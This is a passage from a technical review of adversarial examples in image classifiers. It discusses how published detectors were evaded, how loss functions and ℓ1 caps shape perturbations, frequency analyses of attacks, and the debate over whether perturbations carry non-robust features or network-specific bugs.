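| MNIST | 700th to 784th | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500th to 3,072nd | 100% | 92.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 10,000th to 12,288th | 100% | 92.4% |

Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to evade the detector. They added a penalty to the attack's objective to keep the variance within one standard deviation of the average for unaltered images. With this penalty, the attack produced no adversarial MNIST digits and failed on 92% of CIFAR-10 images.

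Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, reproduced the MNIST result with their own attack and traced it to the border of the image. MNIST digits sit in the middle of a 28 × 28 grid, and the pixels around the edge are almost always exactly zero. The last 74 components consist mainly of these border pixels and together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training images. Because the score divides by the standard deviation along each component, even a slight change at the border produces an enormous score. If the standard deviation is 10⁻¹⁵, a change of 0.01 becomes 10¹³. Hendrycks and Gimpel had found that every FGSM image on MNIST was more than ten billion standard deviations from the average.

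On CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no blank border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between adversarial and natural images. Hendrycks and Gimpel's high CIFAR-10 scores therefore probably came from the attacks they used. Their FGSM step was 10/255 per value, which gives an ℓ2 length of about 2.2 if every value changes. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations had an average ℓ2 length of only 0.17 on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, so they could add far less energy to any component.

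Adversarial examples can be made without changing the last principal components. Carlini and Wagner restricted their attack to the first components, which leaves the coefficients that the detector examines unchanged, and it still worked. They also tested a defence that discards the later components before classifying the image, and found that it made a convolutional network no more robust. So Hendrycks and Gimpel failed to evade their own detector because their search missed examples that exist.

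### Ten detectors, one strong attack

Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from seven papers, including the principal-component detector. Most had looked convincing against weak attacks. The table covers three of the ten. Its last two columns give the average ℓ2 distance to an adversarial example, first for an attack on the undefended network and then for an attack designed to evade the detector as well.

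| Detector | FGSM and JSMA examples caught | Carlini–Wagner examples caught | Distance, no detector | Distance, evading the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| extra class for adversarial images (MNIST) | nearly 100% | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| second network reading the hidden layers (CIFAR-10) | 99% | 81% | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| variation between randomised predictions (MNIST) | 96% | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |

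The 81% in the second row came with false alarms on 28% of natural images, so the detector was of little use against the stronger attack even before anyone tried to evade it. A fourth detector measured how close an image's hidden features were to those of training images from the predicted class, on the assumption that adversarial examples would be further away. On CIFAR-10, however, the adversarial version scored as more typical than the original for 80% of images.

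To evade a detector, Carlini and Wagner usually merged it with the classifier into a single function with one extra output, "adversarial", and attacked that function. The randomised detector still caught 60% of the examples made this way, because its score depends on probabilities instead of logits. They then chose a set of fixed random versions of the network and used the sum of their logit losses, which fooled both the network and the detector 98% of the time.

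Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known intrinsic property separates adversarial examples from natural images. The randomised detector is a partial exception, because evading it on CIFAR-10 took perturbations about five times as large, though still invisible. They considered it the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken. Like the noise-based detector by Roth and colleagues, it mainly catches examples close to the decision boundary, so an attacker can evade it with a larger perturbation.

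### Changes across the image or only on salient parts

The loss function can also affect where a perturbation falls. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab and colleagues, 2021) compares four losses on 19 CIFAR-10 networks trained for robustness. Every attack used Auto-PGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The mean ℓ2 size of the perturbations was 0.52 with cross-entropy, 0.56 with the Carlini–Wagner margin, 0.55 with the DLR loss and 0.19 with Jitter, the loss the paper introduces. In its example pictures, the cross-entropy attack changed nearly every pixel, while Jitter mainly changed the most distinctive parts of the image.

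(A perturbation that used the whole budget on every value would have a length of 1.74. The averages are much lower, perhaps because they cover all test images, including those that the networks already got wrong.)

Of the four losses, only Jitter was set to minimise size. Let p be the network's probabilities after rescaling, and Y a list with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Jitter is

‖p + noise − Y‖₂ while the answer is right

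‖p + noise − Y‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂ once it is wrong

After the first success, a shorter perturbation therefore gives a higher loss, and the attack replaces its current result only with another successful one. The other three losses do not depend on the perturbation's length. Minimising ℓ2 length favours leaving pixels unchanged if they contribute little, so the contrast in the pictures probably reflects this difference in objectives. Schwinn and colleagues did not report a test of cross-entropy with the same division by length, which would have settled the matter. Either way, the wide coverage of the cross-entropy perturbations was not a property of the networks, which also had adversarial examples with much smaller changes.

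Jitter also found more adversarial examples than the other losses on all 19 networks, although on 16 of them it lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point more than the next best loss. The largest difference was on Jin and Rinard's network, which has logits close to zero. Cross-entropy left it with 52.33% accuracy, DLR with 21.33% and Jitter with 7.54%. Rescaling the logits accounted for 34 points of the improvement over cross-entropy, and the noise for about 11.

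The noise also affects which mistakes the network makes. With the DLR loss, the networks mostly confused particular pairs of classes, such as cats with dogs and cars with trucks. Adding noise makes the attack explore other directions, and on one network it led to errors between many more pairs of classes. A table of a network's mistakes under attack therefore depends partly on the loss.

### How concentrated an ℓ1 perturbation has to be

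Attacks with an ℓ1 budget tend to make large changes to a few values, as in the earlier two-pixel example. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) tests whether real attacks need such large changes by keeping the ℓ1 budget, B, and capping the change to any single value at c.

They measured concentration by the largest change and by the effective support,

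S = ‖δ‖₁² / ‖δ‖₂²

which is roughly the number of values that share the total change. Suppose an image has four values, the budget is 0.4 and the classifier's margin is 1.3. The margin falls by 5, 4, 3 and 2 for each unit of change in the four values.

| Attack | Changes | Effective support | Fall in margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no cap | 0.4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 2.0 | wrong answer |
| cap of 0.2 during the attack | 0.2, 0.2, 0, 0 | 2 | 1.8 | wrong answer |
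| cap of 0.1 during the attack | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 4 | 1.4 | wrong answer |
| no cap, then clipped to 0.1 | 0.1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | right answer |

The third and fourth attacks are subject to the same limits. The third succeeds because it can use the rest of its budget on other values, whereas clipping a finished perturbation loses that part of the budget.

Shirian and colleagues therefore enforce the cap after every step of the attack. If a step leads to a perturbation v that breaks the limits, they replace it with the nearest one that meets them all:

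δᵢ = clip(sign(vᵢ) · max(|vᵢ| − λ, 0), −c, c)

The clipping range is narrower where a change of size c would take the pixel value outside the valid range. If the clipped perturbation already fits within B, λ is zero. Otherwise, the program searches for the λ that makes the total size of the changes exactly B. For example, with B = 0.4 and c = 0.2, λ is 0.15, and proposed changes of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.2, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.

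They applied this to three attacks: an ℓ1 version of Auto-PGD, FMN (a minimum-norm attack) and SLIDE, a form of PGD that changes only the values with the largest slopes. They ran each attack on six ordinary networks, two each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, making 18 settings. The ℓ1 budget was 4 for the CIFAR networks and 20 for ImageNet. In each setting, they looked for the tightest of six caps, from 64/255 down to 2/255, that kept at least 95% of the attack's uncapped success rate.

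A cap of 32/255 or less was enough in all 18 settings. At the selected caps, the median largest change fell by 80% and the median effective support nearly tripled, while the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success. The table shows some of the Auto-PGD results.

| Network | Selected cap | Success without cap | Success with cap | Fall in largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | 16/255 | 96.04% | 92.65% | 80% |
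| WideResNet-28-10 (CIFAR-100) | 2/255 | 97.38% | 98.26% | 97% |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 4/255 | 89.03% | 84.99% | 97% |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 4/255 | 63.50% | 67.25% | 96% |

Two of these summary figures follow partly from the design. Retained success is at least 95% because Shirian and colleagues chose caps that kept it there. The effective support must be at least ‖δ‖₁/c because no value changes by more than c, so a tight cap forces any attack that uses its whole budget to spread the change over many values. The informative result is that the attack still worked with a cap of 2/255, at which a total change of 4 requires altering at least 510 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image.

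Shirian and colleagues also compared perturbations of the same total size. For each successful capped perturbation, they reran the uncapped attack on the same image, with the capped perturbation's ℓ1 size as its budget. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, the uncapped Auto-PGD attack succeeded on 97% of these images. Its median largest change was 0.457, compared with 0.016 for the capped attack, and its effective support was 215 values, compared with 1,770. Most of these images therefore had both a concentrated and a more even adversarial perturbation of the same ℓ1 size, and the attack's settings determined which one it returned.

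The more even perturbations are still sparse, since 1,770 is only about 1% of the values in an ImageNet picture. A small ℓ1 budget leaves little room for anything else, so the norm explains why the changes are confined to a small part of the image, but the very large individual changes come mainly from the attack. The capped perturbations also changed the image less according to LPIPS and DISTS, two measures that use a neural network to estimate how different two images look. For Auto-PGD on the ResNet-50, the median distance fell by 68% for LPIPS and 62% for DISTS.

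Clipping the finished perturbation was much less successful than enforcing the cap during the attack. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with a cap of 16/255, Auto-PGD and FMN each succeeded on about 92% of images when they enforced the cap during the attack. When Shirian and colleagues clipped the perturbations afterwards, the success rates fell to 46.72% for Auto-PGD and 3.83% for FMN. FMN was bound to lose more, because its perturbations end so close to the decision boundary that removing even a little of the change can restore the correct classification. Someone who ran only the clipping test, which needs less computation, would have wrongly concluded that ℓ1 attacks need large individual changes.

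The uncapped attack was not always a strong baseline. On the ImageNet transformer, ViT-B/16, Auto-PGD's success rate rose from 63.50% without a cap to 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Since every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, the uncapped attack must have missed many adversarial examples. The success rate with the selected cap of 4/255 was 106% of the uncapped rate but 85% of the best rate. The baseline was better on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, where uncapped Auto-PGD succeeded on 96.2% of 1,000 images and an ℓ1 version of AutoAttack on 98.5%.

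Adversarially trained networks gave more varied results. The table shows the tightest cap that kept 95% of each attack's success.

| Network | Auto-PGD | SLIDE |
|---|---|---|
| trained for ℓ1 robustness (CIFAR-10) | 32/255 | 64/255 |
| trained for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ robustness (CIFAR-10) | 64/255 | 64/255 |
| transformer trained for ℓ∞ robustness (CIFAR-10) | none | 64/255 |
| transformer trained for ℓ∞ robustness (ImageNet) | none | 4/255 |

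Auto-PGD lost more than 5% of its success under every cap against the two transformers trained for ℓ∞ robustness. This is plausible because ℓ∞ training teaches a network to resist small changes to all values at once, so an attacker with a small total budget has to rely on a few large changes. In these cases, the need to concentrate the perturbation seems to come from the network. SLIDE's 4/255 on ImageNet is weak evidence against this, because SLIDE fooled the network on only 6% of images even without a cap, compared with 21% for Auto-PGD.

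### Are adversarial perturbations high-frequency noise?

Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency patterns vary slowly across the image, like a gradual change in brightness, and high-frequency ones alternate from one pixel to the next. Many researchers believed that adversarial perturbations were mainly high-frequency, and some proposed defences that blur or compress the image to remove fine detail.

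One of the ten defences in Carlini and Wagner's study replaces each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it. This corrected the network's answer on 80% of the adversarial examples they had made without accounting for the blur. But when they attacked the blur and the network together, the average distance to an adversarial example did not increase. The 80% figure therefore applies only to the perturbations that the first attack found, since adversarial examples that survive blurring were, on average, just as close to the original images.

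In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) measured the frequencies in successful PGD perturbations on CIFAR-10. For an ordinary network, the energy was spread evenly over all frequencies, so the perturbations were high-frequency only compared with natural images, in which low frequencies dominate. For an adversarially trained network, the perturbations were concentrated at low frequencies, as natural images are. Yin and colleagues cautioned that such statistics depend on how the attacker constructs the perturbation, and said this had led to many false claims about detecting adversarial examples.

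They also tested the networks without an attack, by adding single wave patterns of a fixed ℓ2 length to the images, one frequency at a time, and recording the error rate. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained one was much more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the lowest. The shift in PGD's perturbations therefore matches a real difference between the networks.

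Yin and colleagues studied PGD's perturbations only on CIFAR-10. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) repeated this kind of analysis on larger images and found that the pattern depends on the dataset. In ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, the gradients that PGD follows leaned towards high frequencies. In ordinary ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet networks, they were already concentrated at low to middle frequencies, and adversarial training there concentrated them further. A possible reason is that ImageNet classifiers rely more on low frequencies. When Maiya and colleagues removed 90% of the lowest quarter of the frequencies during training, accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10 and 35% on ImageNet.

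The attack's sign step could have distorted these results. Maiya and colleagues note that taking signs moves some low-frequency information into high frequencies. If the gradient is a smooth wave across a row of pixels, its signs form a square wave, which has about 19% of its energy at higher frequencies. An ℓ∞ perturbation can therefore be more high-frequency than the gradient used to compute it. But the differences between datasets also appeared under an ℓ2 attack, which doesn't take signs, and with a second network, VGG-16. They remained after Maiya and colleagues shrank the larger images, so image size does not explain them.

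Later studies support the idea that frequency sensitivity depends on the dataset. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that CIFAR-10 networks are sensitive to both low- and high-frequency perturbations, while Tiny-ImageNet networks are sensitive mainly to low-frequency ones. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) finds that an ordinary ImageNet transformer relies less on high frequencies under 20-step PGD than its CIFAR-10 counterpart.

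Attackers can also choose the frequencies. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) attacked models that answer questions about images, confining PGD to one frequency band at a time. With a budget of 8/255, the low-frequency version succeeded 79% of the time, and the high-frequency version was also highly effective. An unrestricted attack therefore uses the frequencies that are easiest to exploit, and a defence that blocks them leaves others open.

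### Patterns that persist across attacks

The effects of the dataset and of adversarial training on frequency are the best-supported patterns, since the dataset effect appeared under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks and the training effect also appeared in the wave-pattern test, which uses no attack. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) removed the high frequencies from natural and adversarial images, then restored them step by step. As more were restored, the gap in accuracy between the two kinds of image widened for FGSM, Carlini–Wagner, PGD and AutoAttack. However, severe filtering also removes much of what a network needs to classify natural images, which keeps the gap small at first, so the result does not prove that high frequencies cause most of the loss in accuracy.

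Basile, Karantzas and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency maps reveal the correlation between Adversarial Attacks and Implicit Bias*, compared the frequencies that attacks exploit with those that a network normally uses. For each image, they trained two maps that multiply every frequency by a number between 0 and 1, with a penalty that pushes the numbers towards 0. The first map keeps only the frequencies the network needs to classify the original image correctly, and the second keeps only those it needs to still misclassify the adversarial version. The table compares the two sets of maps for a CIFAR-10 ResNet-20. The correlation measure, which also captures nonlinear relationships, shows how well one set predicts the other.

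| Attack | Average cosine between the maps | Nonlinear correlation |
|---|---|---|
| FMN | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| PGD | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| DeepFool | 0.48 | 0.62 |

The figures barely vary between attacks, and a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer gave similar figures on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The cosines are weaker evidence than they look, because maps without negative entries can't have a negative cosine. The correlations are more convincing, since a test that shuffled the maps gave about a 1% probability of getting such results by chance. But all three attacks used the ℓ∞ norm, so the experiment doesn't show whether the relationship holds under other norms. The two images in each pair are also nearly identical, which may account for part of the similarity.

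In another experiment, Basile and colleagues did find a difference between attacks. They trained one map per class to undo adversarial changes, using examples from a single attack. Maps trained on examples from FMN, a minimum-norm attack, restored accuracy to 77% on examples from DeepFool, also a minimum-norm attack, but only to 43% on examples from PGD, a fixed-budget attack. The similar correlations therefore do not mean that the attacks produce interchangeable perturbations.

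*Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021) proposes detecting AutoAttack by the recognisable frequency traces its perturbations also leave. The ten earlier detectors failed, which suggests that an attacker who knew about such a detector could avoid leaving these traces. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes an attack that alters an image's compressed representation inside a generative model, whose decoder turns the change into a smooth, low-frequency perturbation. Attacks that change pixels directly spread their energy over higher frequencies. A pattern shared by FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack may therefore come from changing pixels directly rather than from the network.

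## Do perturbations carry real features of the data?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that a classifier can learn to recognise ordinary photographs from adversarial perturbations, most of which look like meaningless noise to people. They attributed adversarial examples to patterns that predict an image's class but that a small perturbation can reverse. Three months later, a reply used a modified attack to make adversarial examples that teach a classifier almost nothing about recognising ordinary photographs.

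### Training on relabelled adversarial images

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, such as how furry the animal in it looks. Suppose there are two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and the feature f averages zero over all images. The feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) > 0

and robust if it stays useful under the worst perturbation within the budget:

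average of [ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second. To test whether perturbations contain such features, the researchers proceeded as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network, a ResNet-50, on the original images.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, and use PGD to make the network predict it. For CIFAR-10 they used 100 steps and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
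3. Label the perturbed image as the target class. A picture that still looks like a dog may now have the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on these images and labels, then test it on unaltered images with their true labels.

The target class was random in one version and always the next class in the list in the other, so in the second version all images of one class got the same wrong label. The table gives the new network's accuracy on unaltered test images. Restricted ImageNet sorts some of ImageNet's classes into nine groups, such as dogs and birds.

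| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| perturbed, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| perturbed, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% and 11%. A network that learned from the visible content of the next-class images would answer wrongly, so the correct answers must come from the perturbations. A perturbation towards "cat" therefore has something in common with real photographs of cats. If it had exploited only an arbitrary flaw in the first network, it would not have helped a second network classify new photographs.

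The random version is weaker evidence, although its accuracy is higher. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) explains why, using the example of a robust feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs and can be shifted by 0.1. Random labels are initially unrelated to this feature, but each perturbation shifts it by 0.1 towards the assigned label, leaving a faint, consistent signal from which a network could learn the feature. If instead every cat is labelled "dog", the feature drops only from 1 to 0.9, so it still strongly indicates a cat and contradicts the label. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) calculated that robust features could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 points of accuracy in a random-label experiment.

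Ilyas and colleagues also ran the next-class version with perturbations computed on an adversarially trained network. The network then trained on the perturbed images gave the true class for 5.8% of test images and the next class for 65.5%, so it had mostly learned from the visible content. With perturbations from the ordinary network, the figures were 43.7% and 16.2%.

### Nakkiran's modified attack

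Nakkiran (Distill, 2019) suggested in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that PGD adds features because of the direction in which it searches. Aeroplanes usually appear against a blue sky, so the gradient towards "plane" may make a picture of a dog bluer. The network might be just as easy to fool without the extra blue.

To remove such features, Nakkiran trained ten more networks of the same design as the attacked network, F, from different random weights. Each step of the modified attack follows the gradient that lowers

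L_F(x + δ, t) + average over the ten other networks of L_i(x + δ, y)

where t is the target class and y the true one. The first term pushes F towards the target, and the second keeps the other ten networks right. A change that makes all eleven networks see a plane lowers the first term but raises the second, so the attack favours changes that affect F alone.

Nakkiran used ten attack steps and limited perturbations to 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 2.5 under ℓ2. The middle columns of the table show how often the attack made a CIFAR-10 network predict the target class. The last two columns show how often networks trained on the perturbed images, labeled with the next class, predicted the true class and the next class on unaltered test images.

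| Attack | Success on F | Success on a new network | True class | Next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| modified, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| modified, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The modified attack fooled F almost as often as PGD did, but its examples hardly ever transferred to a new network. Networks trained on them did worse than guessing on the true classes, because they had learned to associate the visible content with the shifted labels. The random-label version better separates the effect of the perturbations from that of the visible content. For this version, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.0% accuracy with ordinary PGD and 11.3% with Nakkiran's modified attack, so the network had learned almost nothing from the modified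 perturbations.

Nakkiran calls such adversarial examples bugs, meaning flaws in one trained network that don't reflect the data. They can occur even where the data seem to have no fragile features. Nakkiran generated images that were all black or all white apart from slight pixel noise, and mislabeled 10% of them. With pixel values around −1 and 1, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when a ResNet-18 was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, changes of 0.01 per pixel altered its prediction on almost every test image. Stopping the training after one pass through the images gave a robust network, so fitting the wrong labels probably caused the weakness.

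### Both results can be true

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They meant that fixing the bugs would leave networks vulnerable, because useful non-robust features would remain. Nakkiran's result is compatible with this. The 2019 experiment shows that some perturbations carry features, and Nakkiran's result shows that others, which stay within the same budget and fool the same network almost as well, do not. A researcher could easily have concluded that all adversarial examples contain features after using only PGD, or that none do after using only the modified attack.

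The reply also supports part of the original explanation. Ilyas and colleagues had trained five network designs on the next-class images, and the designs that learned most from the perturbations were also the ones that the original adversarial examples fooled most often. Engstrom and colleagues found that Nakkiran's examples fit the same trend, since they don't transfer to other networks and networks trained on them learn nothing useful from the perturbations.

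Nakkiran also called the definition of non-robust features vacuous, because for any robust feature one can construct a non-robust one that gives the same values on all natural images. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition admits features that combine a useful robust part with a useless fragile one. But the attack could reverse only the fragile part, so a model trained on the next-class version would learn to associate the robust part with the wrong label. Such features therefore cannot explain the 43.7%.

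The two sides' figures also differ on how strong the features in PGD's perturbations are. Engstrom and colleagues argued that the features are more than a weak side effect, because their network predicted the true class far more often than the next class. In Nakkiran's ℓ∞ run with ordinary PGD, the network predicted the true class 23.7% of the time and the next class 40.4%. The two experiments used different networks, norms, budgets and numbers of steps, so it is unclear which differences mattered.

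### How often PGD finds bugs

Crawford and colleagues measured how many of PGD's adversarial examples are bugs. For each network they attacked, they trained four more with the same design and training method, and compared the four networks' average output on the original and the perturbed image. They divided the difference by the typical difference in output between natural images of the two classes to get a score. A score of 1 means that the perturbation changes the other networks' output as much as a real change of class typically does, and a score near 0 means that it hardly changes their output.

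The table shows the percentage of successful CIFAR-10 adversarial examples that scored below 0.05. The attack was 100-step PGD, aimed at a chosen class under ℓ∞. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly.

| Budget | Ordinary training | SAM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 51.4% | 9.2% | – |
| 3/255 | 32.3% | 8.0% | – |
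| 5/255 | 10.4% | 1.8% | 29.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 26.1% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 18.1% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 2.3% |

Bugs are common at small budgets and rare at large ones. Crawford and colleagues explain that a bug often needs a smaller perturbation than a feature change. Using the minimum-norm attack FMN, they estimated that changing features takes an average perturbation of 0.013 (about 3/255) for the ordinary network and 0.051 (13/255) for the adversarially trained one, which fits the table. With SAM the average was still 0.013, so SAM seems to remove bugs without making the features more robust.

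The table, however, covers only the perturbations that PGD returns, and others may exist within the same budget. At 8/255, only one in a thousand of PGD's examples on the ordinary network scored as a bug, but Nakkiran's attack succeeded on 98.6% of images at that budget while barely affecting other networks. PGD also keeps changing the image after it has fooled the network, which probably favours perturbations that also affect other networks. A minimum-norm attack might return more bugs, but Crawford and colleagues did not test this, because they used one such attack, FMN, only to measure distances.

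Bugs are also easy to disrupt. At a perturbation size of 16/255, random shifts, flips, small rotations and colour changes left 95.1% of ordinary PGD examples in the target class. The same changes left only 3.9% of the examples made with Nakkiran's method in the target class and returned 85.7% to their true class.

### Are the features useful for other kinds of learning?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argued that a real feature should help in more than one kind of learning. They compared ordinary training on labelled images with three self-supervised methods, which learn without labels. The three were contrastive learning, which matches different versions of the same picture, masked image modelling, which fills in hidden patches, and diffusion models, which remove noise.

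Li and colleagues built their training sets as in another of Ilyas and colleagues' experiments. They took an unrelated image, changed it until a network's last hidden layer responded to it almost as it did to a target image, and gave it the target's label. The resulting images contain mainly robust features if the network was adversarially trained, and mainly non-robust features if it was trained normally. Li and colleagues trained with each method on both sets, added a simple classifier on top, and divided its accuracy by the same method's accuracy on natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four scores was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one kind of learning.

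Part of this gap is expected, because each image in the non-robust set still shows its original, unrelated subject, and a method that trains without labels is unlikely to learn a faint perturbation over visible shapes. Another of their experiments largely avoids this problem by starting from random noise and using perturbations made on self-supervised networks. Contrastive learning reached 60.02% accuracy from contrastive perturbations, while ordinary supervised training reached only 18.71% from the same images. The non-robust features a network can use therefore do seem to depend on how it learns. This limits the original claim without contradicting it, because Ilyas and colleagues had defined usefulness by how well a feature predicts the label.

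Li and colleagues made these CIFAR-10 sets with PGD under ℓ2 and did not repeat the construction with another attack. They did use AutoAttack to check a related claim, that ordinary training on the robust set produces a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues had measured 21.85% accuracy under PGD at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, compared with 70.90% for an adversarially trained network. Li and colleagues measured 18.93% under AutoAttack at the same budget, and 12.37% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, where PGD gave 14.35%. Robustness was low under both attacks, and PGD overstated it only slightly.

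They inferred that robust features alone are not enough to make a network robust. Crawford and colleagues disagree about the reason. Their network trained on a robust set kept 2.0% accuracy at 8/255, while an adversarially trained one kept 61.6%. If bugs had caused the difference, most of the successful adversarial examples should have scored near 0, but only 6.4% scored below 0.05. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the network had again learned non-robust features, even from a set designed to exclude them.

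### Superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that adversarial examples arise from how a network stores its features. A layer with 20 units has room for 20 features at right angles to one another. If only a few features are active at a time, the layer can store many more by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Overlapping features interfere with one another, and an attacker can choose a perturbation that makes the interference add up.

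Suppose a feature overlaps with 99 others by 0.2 each. Changing each of those by 0.05 in the right direction shifts the first feature's reading by 99 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.99. The combined change has an ℓ2 length of about 0.50, and changing the first feature directly by that length would shift its reading about half as much. This resembles Goodfellow and colleagues' linearity argument, with features in place of pixels.

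Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 artificial features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and the networks generally became more vulnerable, although vulnerability dipped once. Adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability. Their main attack added a little noise and took one gradient step under ℓ2. An attack computed directly from the networks' weights showed the same overall trend.

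The evidence from real networks is less direct because nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned collection. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of ResNet-18s more accurately when the networks had been adversarially trained, which suggests that these networks have less superposition. Gorton and Lewis then counted the active features in a ResNet-18 under two attacks.

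| Part of the network | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| first layer | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| third stage | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| fourth stage | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

The effect would seem to disappear in the later layers if FGSM were the only attack tested, but with PGD it is largest there. Gorton and Lewis think that an attack with many steps exploits interference that builds up from layer to layer. But an autoencoder trained on natural images may also need more features to represent unfamiliar activity, whatever its cause.

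They suggest that superposition could explain the 2019 result too, because perturbations would contain combinations of useful features that interfere with one another. Superposition might also explain Nakkiran's bugs if features overlap differently in each trained network, but they did not test that. They acknowledge that superposition may be only one of several causes.

### Non-robust features in 2026

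Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random-label experiment on five sets of medical images, using 100 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 to make the perturbations. The new networks reached 59.24% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. Mouton and colleagues infer that the networks used non-robust features alone. That conclusion is too strong, because random labels let robust features leak in and the researchers did not report the next-class version.

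They also compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which rely mainly on robust features. On the tissue slides, the ordinary network was more accurate on normal images (88.55% against 76.08%) but less accurate on images altered by blur, noise and similar changes (24.89% against 45.78%). Non-robust features may therefore help only when new images closely resemble the training images.

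Mouton and colleagues used AutoAttack to check robustness, but built their training sets only with PGD. Ilyas, Nakkiran and Crawford and their colleagues also used only PGD to build the training sets for their relabelling experiments, apart from Nakkiran's modification. None of them trained a network on perturbations from a minimum-norm attack such as DeepFool, or from an ℓ0 attack such as σ-zero. Such perturbations could contain fewer features than PGD's, or different ones.

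*Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) takes the 2019 finding as established and applies it to privacy. Torp and colleagues studied attacks that reconstruct people's faces from a trained face-recognition network. Training a network to prefer non-robust features cut the reconstruction rate from 84% to 6.5%, presumably because such features contain little that a person would recognise. Across several existing defences, lower robust accuracy was associated with better privacy, and Torp and colleagues treat low robust accuracy as a sign of reliance on non-robust features. But bugs also lower robust accuracy, and Crawford and colleagues' results with SAM suggest that the number of bugs can change while the features stay equally fragile.
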